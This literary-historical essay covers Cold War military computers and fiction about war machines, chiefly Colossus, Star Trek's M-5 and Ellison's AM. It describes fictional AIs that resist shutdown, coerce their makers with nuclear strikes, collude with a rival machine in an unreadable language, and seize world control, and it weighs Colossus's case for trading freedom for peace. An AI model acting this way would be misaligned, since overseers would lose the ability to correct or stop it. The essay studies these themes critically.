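# Computers Built for War That Escape Control: How Fiction Since the 1960s Framed the Risk

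## The military computers of the Cold War and the stories written about them

A war computer is a real or imagined computer that detects attacks, commands forces or fights a war. The United States Air Force began building real ones in the 1950s to defend North America against Soviet bombers. In the same decade, science fiction writers wrote about machines that wage war, and in the 1960s novels and films brought the subject to a wide public. In the best-known works, the machine departs from its designed purpose, meaning what its builders wanted it to achieve, including what they took for granted and never wrote down. The writers disagree about why, and their answers are easier to follow with some knowledge of what the real computers did and of the nuclear strategy that made governments want them.

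### SAGE and the case for automation

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and it had bombers that could reach the United States across the Arctic. American radars stood far apart and could not detect aircraft below the horizon. A bomber that flew low for about a tenth of its journey could reach almost any American city undetected. A committee under George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that the country needed many radars set close together and a central computer to combine their reports. The computer would have to work in real time, keeping pace with the aircraft it was tracking. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the university founded to carry out Valley's plan, computer manufacturers dismissed him as a crackpot. He found a suitable machine at MIT, the half-built Whirlwind, which engineers had begun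 as part of a flight simulator.

This work led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. When a radar picked up an aircraft, it sent the position by telephone line to a "direction centre", a building that housed two identical computers, one running and one in reserve. The computer merged the reports of several radars into a single track and passed it to air bases, missile batteries and neighbouring centres. Once fighters were in the air, the centre sent them updated target positions until they met the bombers. The fighters then reported the result so the centre could decide whether to send more.

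The system was called "semi-automatic" because people remained part of the process. Each centre had more than 100 operator stations, where Air Force staff identified aircraft by pointing a light-sensitive gun at the screen. But the engineers had already automated more of the work in one trial, when they connected Whirlwind to the autopilot of a B-26 aircraft. The computer steered the plane towards its target, and once the pilot saw the target, he let the autopilot finish the interception.

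The main argument for these computers was the complexity of air battles. Before SAGE, crews followed a battle by marking tracks on plexiglass with grease pencils. The Dupuy Institute, a military-history research group, puts the Cold War bomber fleets at about 2,750 American and 2,200 Soviet aircraft, and calls tracking a battle of that size by hand untenable.

Some in the Air Force doubted that spending on air defence was worthwhile. *The Birth of SAGE*, an Air Force historical study by McMullen, records estimates that the radar network of 1950 would stop only 5 to 30 per cent of an attacking force. Scientists who met at Lincoln Laboratory in the summer of 1952 believed that automatic control, distant radars and better weapons could raise the figure to 60 or 70 per cent. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, answered that a defence which stopped a quarter of the attackers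 was already highly capable, and that America's own striking force was the best protection. The Soviet hydrogen bomb test of August 1953 seems to have settled the argument inside the Eisenhower administration in favour of automation.

Each SAGE computer weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes, and its program ran to more than half a million lines. IBM, which built the machines, cites a common estimate of $8 billion for the whole project and says that SAGE supplied 80 per cent of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. The first centre opened in July 1958 and the full network in 1963. Historians count between 22 and 27 installations. Volmar (2019) recounts in *The Computer in the Garbage Can* that the Air Force started work on nearly two dozen computerised command systems in the late 1950s, most of which descended from SAGE in some fashion.

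It is doubtful that SAGE would have worked in a war. Lincoln Laboratory reports that in 1957 its prototype could guide fighters to almost every attacker, as long as the raid did not exceed the system's capacity. But the historian Paul Edwards wrote that an enemy could easily have jammed SAGE, that its testers fudged the trials, and that its control centres would have been among the first things destroyed. Volmar broadly accepts this criticism.

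Volmar also questions whether the computer was developed in response to the threat. He cites Norman Kristy, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who reported in 1963 that people often described SAGE as "designed backward", because a fast computer was available and needed a use just when air defence needed help. The dates partly support this. Project Whirlwind's *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers* (1948) went to MIT's Karl Compton a year before the Soviet bomb test, with a covering letter from staff who were already convinced that digital computers had broad military uses. Speed and complexity were real problems, but they only partly explain why the machines were built.

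### Missiles, deterrence and the shrinking of decision time

By 1963 the Soviet Union had put more money into missiles than into bombers, and SAGE could do nothing against missiles. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes notes that operators pencilled on the backs of console knobs, including "Don't you feel useless".

The radar line that the Air Force built across the Arctic in the 1950s was meant to give three to six hours' notice of a bomber attack, but an intercontinental missile arrives in 30 minutes or less. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated that the president would have at most ten of those minutes to decide whether to fire back (The Japan Times, 2017). The new task for computers was therefore early warning, which meant working with radars and satellites to report a missile attack before it landed. The first large early-warning system, the Ballistic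 Missile Early Warning System, went into service in the early 1960s and gave about 15 minutes' notice. Satellites that could detect the launch itself followed in the early 1970s. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for air and missile warning, passed the alerts to the Pentagon and to military commanders. Several of the alerts it passed on in 1979 and 1980 were false.

Those minutes mattered so much because of the theory of deterrence, which holds that a country can prevent an attack by making retaliation certain enough. Under this theory, as the literary scholar Paul Brians points out in *The History of Nuclear War in Fiction*, a leader must convince the enemy that he is determined to fight, if necessary, a war that would be a catastrophe for his own nation. Deterrence weakens if a surprise attack could destroy most of the missiles in their silos, because retaliation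 would no longer be certain and an enemy might be tempted to strike first.

One remedy is launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy weapon has landed. The incoming warheads would then hit empty silos. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, raised the possibility with President Eisenhower in 1959. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, thought in 1970 that it would make an attack on American missile fields risky and unattractive for the Soviet Union. On this view, the capability deters an attack even if it is never used.

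The objection to launching missiles on warning is that sensors can be wrong and a missile cannot be called back. Under a 1958 procedure, bombers could take off on an alert, fly to "failsafe" points near Soviet territory and wait for an order to attack or go home. National Security Archive (2001), which published the declassified papers, notes that the Minuteman missile, which crews could launch within seconds, allowed no such arrangement. As early as July 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever fire "irrecallable" missiles on the word of a warning system alone. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under President Kennedy, is said to have furiously told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he was secretary, even if it had to buy 10,000 Minutemen so that enough would survive an attack.

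A force large enough or well enough protected to survive a first strike would have made haste unnecessary. The United States nevertheless added a quick-launch option to its war plan in 1979. National Security Archive (2019) reproduces a protest by William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, who wrote that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. In a directive on launch on warning, President Reagan said that the country did not rely on it irrevocably, but that Soviet planners must stay uncertain about it. Soviet policy is less well documented, but Blair argued that launch on warning became central there too as Soviet sensors improved.

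Speed, as well as complexity, was an argument for automation. Within 15 minutes, people had to detect the attack, judge whether it was real, reach the president, obtain a decision and transmit it to the crews. McNamara assured a senator in 1961 that this was enough time. The National Security Archive doubts it, because the Atlas missiles then in use were cumbersome and could not launch at short notice unless crews had already fuelled them. Automating any step left more time for the others. In the American system, though, computers provided information and calculations, while the decision to launch stayed with the president or with commanders he had authorized in advance. Fiction writers asked what would happen if machines made that decision too.

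### When the stories appeared

Stories about machines that displace people are much older than the computer. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) traces the fear to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) and identifies E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which humanity depends on one central machine, as the first masterpiece on the theme. By the 1930s the theme was commonplace. The *Computers* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that artificial brains in the early pulp magazines tended to go mad and turn against their creators. After the giant electronic computers of the 1940s appeared, writers imagined immense installations of panels and switches that might run a whole society, as well as walking, talking robots.

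Stories about war machines formed a distinct group in the 1950s. Walter M. Miller's "Dumb Waiter" appeared in 1952, Philip K. Dick's "The Defenders" and "Second Variety" in 1953 and his "Autofac" in 1955. David R. Bunch began his Moderan stories in 1959, and Keith Laumer's tales of the self-directing Bolo tanks belong to the same tradition. Most of these machines are weapons, soldiers or factories in the field, and no central computer commands them. Mordecai Roshwald's novel *Level 7* (1959) came closer to the strategic debate by depicting an accidental attack that the other side's machines answer automatically.

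The central works appeared between 1962 and 1970. Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler published *Fail-Safe* in 1962. Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories started in 1963, and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* came out in 1964. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) reached a larger audience as a film in 1970. Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) featured the computer AM, and the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) featured the computer M-5.

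The timing of the fiction matches that of the hardware only loosely, although missile warning also went into service and Minuteman entered its silos in these years. Miller's story came out six years before the first SAGE centre opened, and the air-defence network was already closing sites when Jones and Ellison were writing. The borrowing is easiest to prove in the scenery, because from 1966 film and television producers dressed their sets with panels from scrapped SAGE computers.

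A second wave of these stories came with the films *WarGames* in 1983 and *The Terminator* in 1984. By then the dispute over launch on warning had become public again, and Franklin connects *WarGames* with news of failures at NORAD.

### How often computers start fictional wars

Brians surveyed well over 1,400 items, mainly novels, stories and plays in English up to the mid-1980s, and found that writers did not usually blame the computer for nuclear war. Most fictional nuclear wars begin by accident or from no stated cause. Where an author names an aggressor, it is most often the Soviet Union. Mad generals appear now and then, and mad scientists hardly ever.

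Brians reports in *The Causes of Nuclear War* that computer malfunctions set off some fictional nuclear wars, "though fewer than might be supposed". He says stories about a defence computer so intelligent that it takes control of humanity are more common, citing the Colossus series as an example. He gives no tallies for either kind, so the comparison rests on his reading of the field. The accidents he lists also include mechanical faults, human misjudgement and meteors mistaken for missiles, so a story about accidental war need not be about computers.

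A computer has to work very well to seize power. Much of this fiction is therefore less about machines that break down than about capable ones whose behaviour their builders failed to foresee.

The war computer owes much of its prominence to a few successful works. Brians found that authors seldom published more than two dozen works about nuclear war in a year, and few of those reached many readers. *Fail-Safe*, *Dr. Strangelove* and the films of 1983 and 1984 did reach a mass audience, but they differ on what goes wrong.

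The works offer four explanations for why a machine's behaviour departs from its intended purpose. The first is that it pursues its goal exactly as people stated it, but by means or to an extent that they would reject. The second is that it acquires goals of its own, which may set it against its builders. The third is that weapons keep doing what they were built to do after the war has lost its purpose or the people fighting it are gone. The fourth is that people have committed themselves to an automatic system that, without any ability to think, turns an error or a fixed rule into a war before anyone can stop it.

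## Computers that carry out their orders too literally: Colossus and M-5

A machine with no malice or faulty circuit can still do harm by following an order literally, because its makers left out something they took for granted. D. F. Jones built his novel *Colossus* (1966) on this idea. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had argued for it more carefully in the journal *Science* six years earlier.

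### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with programs that play games. IBM had a checkers program that used its past games to adjust the weight it gave each feature of a position, such as pieces won or freedom to move. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener thought it quite likely that somebody would apply the same technique to the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

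Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably leave nobody alive. Its builders would have to train it on war games, as armies train their officers, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

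Norbert Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. His son dies in an accident at the factory, and the company sends £200 in sympathy. In his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener applied the story to war. He warned that a machine set to win will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its programmers have written survival into the definition of victory. He made the point again that February in an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. He said that anyone who gives a computer a test for winning had better be sure that the test is "what you really want and not a formalization of what you want".

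Wiener's argument also depends on whether people can stop the machine. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and correcting course. A fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing, so they may not know to turn it off until it is too late. In another of Wiener's stories, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the spell that stops it. He might have drowned if he had needed to look it up in his master's library. Wiener therefore concluded that if we use a machine whose action is too fast and too final for us to interrupt, we must be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we desire.

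Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passages. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from occasional malfunctions, produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer set. To believe otherwise, he argued, was to believe in magic or to believe that human will is an illusion. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

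Samuel's reply is a good answer to part of Wiener's argument. Wiener had also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves, arguing that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that more capable machines would come closer to dominating their owners. That comparison suggests a machine with a will, which Samuel said could not exist. But the war-game example does not require a will. The machine is programmed only to win under the rules its programmers wrote, and its ruinous policy is a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, a mechanism he described correctly but took as reassurance.

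Wiener and Samuel were closer about blame than their quarrel suggests. Wiener told the magazine that if people let machines outdo them, it would be suicide, not assassination by the machine. Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified, since computers had contributed so much to human progress. That judgement seems fair for computers in general, but it has little bearing on the launch decision, which American presidents had not handed to a machine.

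### Colossus, step by step

In *Colossus*, a government does hand over control of its nuclear weapons. Jones set the novel in the 1990s, in a United States of North America whose chief computer scientist, Charles Forbin, has built a machine inside the Rocky Mountains to control them. Joseph Sargent's 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, keeps the outline and changes some events. At every stage of the plot, one can identify what the makers had asked for and what they had left out.

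The government asks Colossus to defend the country and so prevent war. It expects an unemotional, logical and impregnable computer to do this better than a person could. Deterrence theory supports that view, because an enemy might hope to frighten a president out of retaliating but could not hope to frighten a machine. Forbin doubts that anyone should give a computer absolute military power, but the President is eager to be rid of the burden. Neither tells Colossus that the nation should go on governing itself while the machine keeps the peace, because both take this for granted.

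The makers then seal the installation. In the film, Colossus has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat, and nobody can get in once it is running. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the novel, quotes the boast that "no human being can touch Colossus". The makers wanted to protect it from enemy sabotage, but they left themselves no way to intervene. Pynadath (2007), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, contrasts Colossus with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An astronaut can deactivate the higher functions of HAL, which comes from a space programme, whereas Colossus comes from a military programme whose sponsors, Pynadath suggests, were more paranoid about other people than about the technology.

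Soon after its activation, Colossus reports the existence of Guardian, a Soviet defence computer that American intelligence had not identified. Colossus is still doing its job at this point, since its orders include watching for threats. It then asks for a direct line to Guardian, and Guardian asks its own makers for the same. In the novel, Forbin agrees because the request seems consistent with the defence mission.

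Colossus's order to prevent war does not name a side. An enemy machine with the same goal is therefore a natural partner, because together the two control nearly all the weapons that matter. The makers had assumed that Colossus would prevent war on their behalf and keep their secrets, but they wrote neither assumption into the goal. In the film, the two computers start with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour, and are soon communicating in a form that no human can interpret.

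The American and Soviet leaders become alarmed and cut the line. Both computers demand that it be restored, and when the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. The computers can shoot the missiles down but refuse to until the line is restored. In the novel, the governments restore it in time, though the interceptions still kill thousands of people. In the film, the Soviet side reconnects Guardian too late, and Colossus's missile destroys an oil complex and a nearby town.

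Colossus now deters the leaders who had it built, making punishment so certain that they stop disobeying. They had asked for a machine that would carry out a nuclear threat without hesitation, but had not restricted its threats to other countries.

Colossus's orders also explain why it insists on the link. Information, weapons and continued operation help a system achieve almost any goal, and writers on AI call such aims instrumental goals. A computer ordered to prevent war has a reason to protect all three, even though nobody told it to value them. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a long review of the film's technology on Sci-fi Interfaces, lists the ways Colossus improves its own reasoning and hardware, seizes weapons and tightens its control over people. It faults Forbin's team for doing nothing to guard against any of this.

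Forbin still plans to disable the warheads quietly during routine maintenance. The computers have his Soviet counterpart killed. Colossus detects the sabotage, and in the novel it sets off one of the doctored warheads in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. In the film it detonates two missiles to teach people not to interfere. The makers had asked only for an end to war, and on a narrow reading these killings are not acts of war, because war needs two sides and only one authority still has nuclear weapons.

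Finally Colossus announces that it rules the world. In the film it offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied dead". Pynadath sets out its argument that its purpose was to prevent war, that it has done so, and that being dominated by a machine is less bad than being dominated by other people. The first two claims are true, but nobody had told Colossus to keep people free while preventing war.

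Literal obedience explains why Colossus seizes power better than it explains what Colossus does with it. Colossus also talks of improving humanity, and it orders an even more advanced computer, for which it plans to clear the Isle of Wight of its residents (in the film, Crete, with half a million people). A more advanced computer might conceivably help it carry out its order to prevent war, but improving humanity has little to do with that order. By the end, Colossus seems to be ruling according to its own programme rather than taking an instruction too far. Jones continued the story in two sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977).

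### A score with something missing

A calculation with invented figures shows how a machine could reach this result without any hostility. Suppose that under human government the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent in any year, and that under machine government it is 0.01 per cent. If the yearly chance is *p* and the years are independent of one another, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

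1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Over 50 years that comes to about 39 per cent under human government and about 0.5 per cent under machine government. A system that scores the two options only on preventing war picks machine government, and would still do so if the gap were a thousand times smaller. Freedom is not part of the score, so no amount of it can affect the choice.

The obvious fix, adding freedom to the system's goals, requires someone to decide how much freedom is worth, what counts as losing it, and what else the goals leave out. The system might leave people free to vote but still read all their letters, or let a city burn because firefighting has no bearing on war. Wiener described this difficulty in 1964. People ordinarily look only so far ahead and deal with new problems as they arise, but he wrote that the designers of a machine that pursues a goal on its own must foresee every step of the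 process.

Laws and contracts are incomplete too, but they seldom lead to disaster, because the people who carry them out share most of the unstated assumptions and can ask questions. Colossus does not share those assumptions, and by the time its makers see what they left out, they can no longer change the order.

### M-5 and the copied mind

The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer", first broadcast on 8 March 1968, seems at first to tell the same story on a smaller scale. Richard Daystrom has designed a computer, M-5, that can run a starship almost without a crew, so that men no longer have to die in space. The fleet installs it on the *Enterprise*, reduces the crew to twenty and arranges mock battles with other ships. According to the production notes in the fan encyclopedia entry *The Ultimate Computer (episode)*, the mathematician Laurence N. Wolfe wrote the original script about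 the machine and its inventor. D. C. Fontana rewrote it around Captain Kirk's fear that a computer would take his job.

M-5 begins by cutting power and life support to empty decks. It wins a surprise drill against two starships, the *Lexington* and the *Excalibur*, without hurting anyone. Next it leaves its course to chase a harmless, unmanned ore freighter and blows it up. Kirk tries to disconnect the computer, but a force field throws him back. A crewman, Harper, moves in to cut the power and dies when M-5 sends a beam through the same spot to draw energy from the engines. When four starships arrive for the scheduled exercise, M-5 attacks them with its weapons at full power and kills everyone on the *Excalibur*.

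Some of M-5's behaviour is literal obedience. It saved energy on the decks nobody was using. Harper's death fits as well, since M-5 needed power, Harper was in the direct path to it, and nothing in its instructions made that a reason to wait. Daystrom argues that Harper simply got in the way, and Kirk asks how long it will be before the rest of the crew does too. When Daystrom orders M-5 to break off its attack on the starships, it replies that its programming includes protection against attack.

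Literal obedience is weakest as an explanation for the worst thing M-5 does. M-5 had already fought two of the same ships in a drill and kept to the rules, so it could tell a mock attack from a real one. A machine that followed its orders to the letter would have done the same again. Since that drill, however, the crew had repeatedly tried to shut it down. Daystrom reveals that he impressed his own "engrams", the patterns of a human mind, on the machine's circuits, and the science officer, Spock, concludes that M-5's drive to preserve itself probably came from them. The entry on M-5 in Memory Alpha, a *Star Trek* encyclopedia, likewise attributes the destruction to an instinct for self-preservation that became dominant. But self-preservation does not explain why M-5 set off after the freighter before anyone had tried to switch it off, and the episode never really explains this.

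Daystrom's method can be read as an answer to Wiener's problem. A programmer who cannot list everything people care about might instead copy the mind of a person who already cares about it. In the episode this partly works. Kirk gets M-5 to agree that murder is contrary to the laws of man and God, then points out that nobody is left alive on the *Excalibur*. M-5 decides that it must die for its crime, lowers the ship's shields and shuts itself down. The same argument would have failed with Colossus, since an order to prevent war does not make killing wrong.

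Daystrom copied his own mind into M-5, which gave it his fear and pride as well as his conscience. The ship's doctor, McCoy, thinks that Daystrom, who won his great prizes young, is desperate to prove himself again. M-5 insists that it must survive so that it can protect mankind, which combines Daystrom's public aim with his private need for the invention to succeed. He could not copy one without the other. The order to save lives was incomplete in the same way as the order given to Colossus, but Daystrom also gave M-5 motives he never meant to include, and these caused much of the killing.

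### Would anyone build it without an off switch?

The most common complaint about *Colossus* is that no sane government would act like this. The critic at Sci-fi Interfaces finds nearly all of the film believable if one accepts an intelligent machine. The major exception is that the engineers make the machine impossible to unplug. Real American planners were more careful and left the launch decision with people.

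In the story's defence, a government that takes deterrence seriously has a motive for removing the machine's off switch. If a president can turn the machine off, an enemy can hope to kill, deceive or frighten the president first, and retaliation becomes less certain. Wiener identified another motive, the wish to escape responsibility for a terrible decision by passing it to a device that nobody fully understands and everybody presumes to be objective. Jones's President, who is so glad to be relieved of his burden, illustrates this well. These motives make the decision to remove the switch intelligible but not likely, and the film's plot depends on two rival governments making the same mistake at about the same time.

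A switch also would not deal with every case that worried Wiener, because somebody has to know in time that it needs pulling. He granted that fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, are useful against a danger that engineers understand, but he thought they were of very little value against one that nobody has recognised.

In *Colossus*, however, the danger is plain early. The leaders are alarmed enough to cut the line before the first missile flies, and they could have ended the danger there if they had also been able to disconnect the computer from its missiles. So the complaint does narrow the case against obedience. An incomplete order becomes a catastrophe only when people cannot withdraw it, and is otherwise a nuisance. Wiener's argument included that condition from the start. He wanted machines to work out what would happen if a government pushed the button and to tell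 it when not to, but never to tell it when to push.

### Peace in exchange for freedom

But Colossus may be right. It prevents nuclear war, and a world under a strict machine could be better than a dead one. The Sci-fi Interfaces critic takes this idea seriously, noting that people already use force on others for their own good, as when an adult snatches a toddler away from traffic. He estimates that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people, and a machine that reasons only in numbers would readily accept a million deaths to end it.

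If, in the earlier example with invented figures, a nuclear war counts as a loss of 100 and fifty years without freedom as a loss of *F*, human government has an expected loss of a little over 39 and machine government has one of 0.5 plus *F*. Machine rule is then better whenever *F* is below about 39, meaning that losing freedom is less than about two-fifths as bad as nuclear war. Many people might accept that. But if the yearly risk of war under human government is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the fifty-year risk falls to about 5 per cent, and machine rule is better only if *F* is below about 4. Even with freedom counted, the answer depends mostly on the yearly risk of war, which nobody knows how to measure.

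The same critic replies that the Cold War ended without a Colossus, thanks to statesmanship, public education and some fear. This is evidence, but weaker than it seems. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the world would still have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without a nuclear war, so having avoided one is compatible with either estimate.

The figure for the machine is more doubtful. It holds only if Colossus keeps preventing wars reliably for decades, and the film offers little evidence of the machine's judgement beyond Forbin's astonishment at its mathematics. The figure also leaves out the people Colossus kills to keep order. If the estimate were wrong, nobody could reverse the arrangement, whereas people who govern themselves badly can try something else. The bargain therefore looks poor unless one is already convinced that nuclear war is close.

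Colossus's makers asked for protection and got a ruler they had never agreed to. Even if it ruled well, their orders would still have failed to say what they meant. Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to regard it with respect and even love. Forbin answers "Never!" in both the film and the novel, but the novel's last word is "Never?", which suggests that Jones was less sure than his hero about how people would eventually feel.

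## Computers that acquire their own goals: AM and Skynet

Colossus has an order to prevent war, and most of what it does follows from that order. AM and Skynet act on goals that nobody gave them. In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the computer AM keeps five people alive underground and tortures them for 109 years. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel, the defence computer Skynet starts a nuclear war. People build the weapons in both works, but the machines decide how to use them, so an incomplete order is not enough to explain what goes wrong.

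### How a computer could want something nobody gave it

Arthur Samuel argued in reply to Norbert Wiener that a machine has no intentions beyond those its programmer supplied. If so, neither AM nor Skynet could acquire its own goals. Samuel's point is true of a program whose rules a person has written one by one. It is less certain of a machine that learns, because its builders choose how it learns and what it learns from, but don't directly choose the result. Samuel's own checkers program learned, but it only got better at winning, which was the purpose he had given it. To acquire a new goal, a machine has to learn goals as well as ways to achieve them.

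Human evolution is one clear precedent for a computer acquiring its own goals. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, but it produced people who use contraception and who want friendship, music and revenge for their own sake, presumably because those wants helped their ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a war computer that learned its job in exercises where destroying the enemy always went with success might come to value the destruction itself, and might carry on when nobody needed it. The precedent shows that this can happen but not that it is likely, because evolution had millions of years and no engineer checking the results.

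*Manacle-Forged Minds*, Ower's 1974 essay in the journal *Diogenes*, finds a version of the argument based on complexity in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A simple tool serves an end outside itself, but electronic machines are, on this view, so intricate that their makers can neither make identical copies nor guarantee that each one will keep to its intended use. The astronauts give their repair pods women's names because every pod has its quirks. The ship's computer, HAL, has neural networks that grew much as a human brain does, and it has pride, guilt and fear. Ower moves rather quickly from quirks to goals, since a machine can have a quirk, such as a car's pull to the left, without having a goal. HAL's brain-like growth supports the argument better, because it means that no one designed HAL's character line by line.

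Ellison and Cameron both have the machine acquire its own goals when it becomes conscious. *Neuroscience in Fiction*, a Scientific American article about Ellison's story, reports that many neuroscientists think consciousness need not be unique to biological tissue. But a machine can pursue a goal without being conscious, as a chess program does. Consciousness matters more for AM than for Skynet because AM resents its condition, and a machine would have to be able to feel to do that.

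### What the name AM means

The story first appeared in the March 1967 issue of the science fiction magazine IF and won a Hugo, one of the field's main awards, the following year. Its five survivors live inside AM, which fills caverns throughout the Earth. One of them, Gorrister, recites the machine's history to comfort another, Benny, whom AM has just blinded. He says the Cold War turned into a third world war that "just kept going" and became so complex that governments needed computers to handle it, the argument the Air Force had made for SAGE. China, Russia and the United States each sank shafts and built an AM, and they kept adding parts until the machines honeycombed the planet.

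Ellison tells the rest of the history through the computer's name. AM first stood for Allied Mastercomputer, a label for a piece of equipment, and then for Adaptive Manipulator, which suggests that the machine had begun to adjust itself to the war. When it became sentient and linked itself up, people called it an Aggressive Menace, but by then it was too late to do anything about it. People chose these names according to what the machine did for them or to them. The machine chose the last name itself, taking the verb from "I am", which doesn't refer to any job. Gorrister connects this name with Descartes's *cogito ergo sum*, "I think, therefore I am".

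Gorrister says only that AM woke, knew who he was and "linked himself". Retellings sometimes have one AM waking up and absorbing the other two. Ower takes the line to mean that all three networks became conscious and then merged. The plot summary in *Short Stories for Students*, a reference series for schools, has the computers linking first and becoming sentient as a result. The order makes some difference, because linking first would make sentience an unintended result of the network's size, while waking first would make the link AM's first independent act. In that case AM joined the enemy's computers as Colossus joined Guardian, but Colossus had an order to prevent war that might explain its choice, and AM did not.

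### What AM kept and what was new

AM killed with the means it was built to use. Once linked, it fed in "all the killing data" until only five people were left alive. Each national AM had presumably held plans for killing the other two powers' people. Running all three sets of plans at once could explain the extermination without any hatred on AM's part, since together they would target all three populations. Ted, the survivor who narrates the story, instead says that AM killed people in a rage.

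AM also kept its makers' thoroughness, and Ted remarks that it is as thorough as its inventors could ever have hoped. It discards its own obsolete parts as ruthlessly as it treats its five captives, who walk through a valley of rusting computer banks on their journey.

AM was built to kill people in a war, but after the last battle it keeps five prisoners who have no military use. It makes them almost immortal and stops them from killing themselves. It has turned Benny, once a brilliant professor, into something like an ape, and Gorrister, once a peace campaigner, into a man who no longer cares about anything. It lets the group walk for weeks towards a store of tinned food and gives them nothing to open the tins with. When the starving Benny attacks Gorrister, Ted sees that death is the only way out. He kills both men with spears of ice, Ellen kills the fifth captive, Nimdok, and Ted kills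 Ellen. AM cannot bring the dead back, but it keeps Ted, the last human, alive by reshaping him into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot harm itself.

AM's hatred is also new. It tells Ted that if the word "hate" were written on every tiny part of its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, this would not equal a billionth of the hatred it feels for humans at that instant.

Ted attributes AM's hatred to its confinement. He says people gave AM sentience by accident and allowed it to think "but to do nothing with it". It could not wander, wonder or belong, so it took revenge. Many readers know a slightly different version, in which AM has creativity it cannot use. In *Created in the Image of God*, Harris-Fain (1991) compared the magazine text with the versions in four of Ellison's books and found the word "creativity" in those of 1979 and 1987, while the earlier versions mention only thinking.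 Ellison seems to have made the motive more specific more than a decade after he invented it.

The explanation has a gap in either version. AM makes a storm-raising bird with a head the size of a mansion, so it can evidently do something with its mind, although Harris-Fain points out that it cannot create or restore human life. It also has nobody like itself to talk to, and it has killed nearly everyone else. Loneliness would fit these facts better than unused creativity, and it might explain why AM keeps the survivors alive while claiming to loathe them.

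Ted also attributes AM's hatred to the "innate loathing" that he says all machines have always held for the soft creatures who built them. This is hard to reconcile with his first reason, that AM hates people because it suffers, since a machine that hated people by nature would not need to suffer first.

### Whether to believe Ted

These contradictions may be Ted's rather than Ellison's. Ted insists that he is the only captive whose mind AM has left alone, but also that the other four have united against him. Henningfeld (2002), in a critical essay for *Short Stories for Students*, compares him with Edgar Allan Poe's mad narrators. She argues that a reader of Poe can eventually work out what really happened, but that Ellison provides no reality outside Ted's mind against which to check his account. On her most sceptical reading, there may never have been five survivors.

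Doubts about Ted's reliability extend to his account of AM's motive. Early in the story he says that none of them knows why AM saved five people, or why it chose these five. After AM enters his mind, he says that he knows. Either AM told him, or he made up an answer while in great pain. Harris-Fain suspects that some of the answer is Ted's own. He finds it hard to imagine a toaster bearing malice towards its makers, and thinks the remark about innate loathing expresses Ted's own hatred of humanity, which happens to match AM's. The critic George Edgar Slusser called Ted the true creator of the hate machine. Harris-Fain does not go that far, because AM's hatred could be entirely Ted's delusion only if the whole story were too.

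Ted seems more reliable about what AM does than about why AM does it. If the captives and the tortures are real, something in AM values keeping these people alive and in pain, whatever Ted believes about the cause. The story never explains why AM chose these five. Ellison returned to that question in a 1995 video game that he scripted and co-designed. According to SF Encyclopedia's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, the game is built around the question and changes many details of the original.

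### What critics have made of the hatred

Ower gives the fullest account of AM's psychology. He sees AM as a pure intellect in Descartes's sense, able to observe and manipulate the world but never join it. Humans escape that isolation through their bodies, in love, imagination and finally death. AM has none of these, so Ower reads its contempt for its captives as disguised envy and a sense of inferiority. In his reading, AM degrades their sexual lives out of jealousy, and its fury at the killings is jealousy of people who can die. AM's habit of cutting out its own circuits also looks to him like a frustrated wish to destroy itself.

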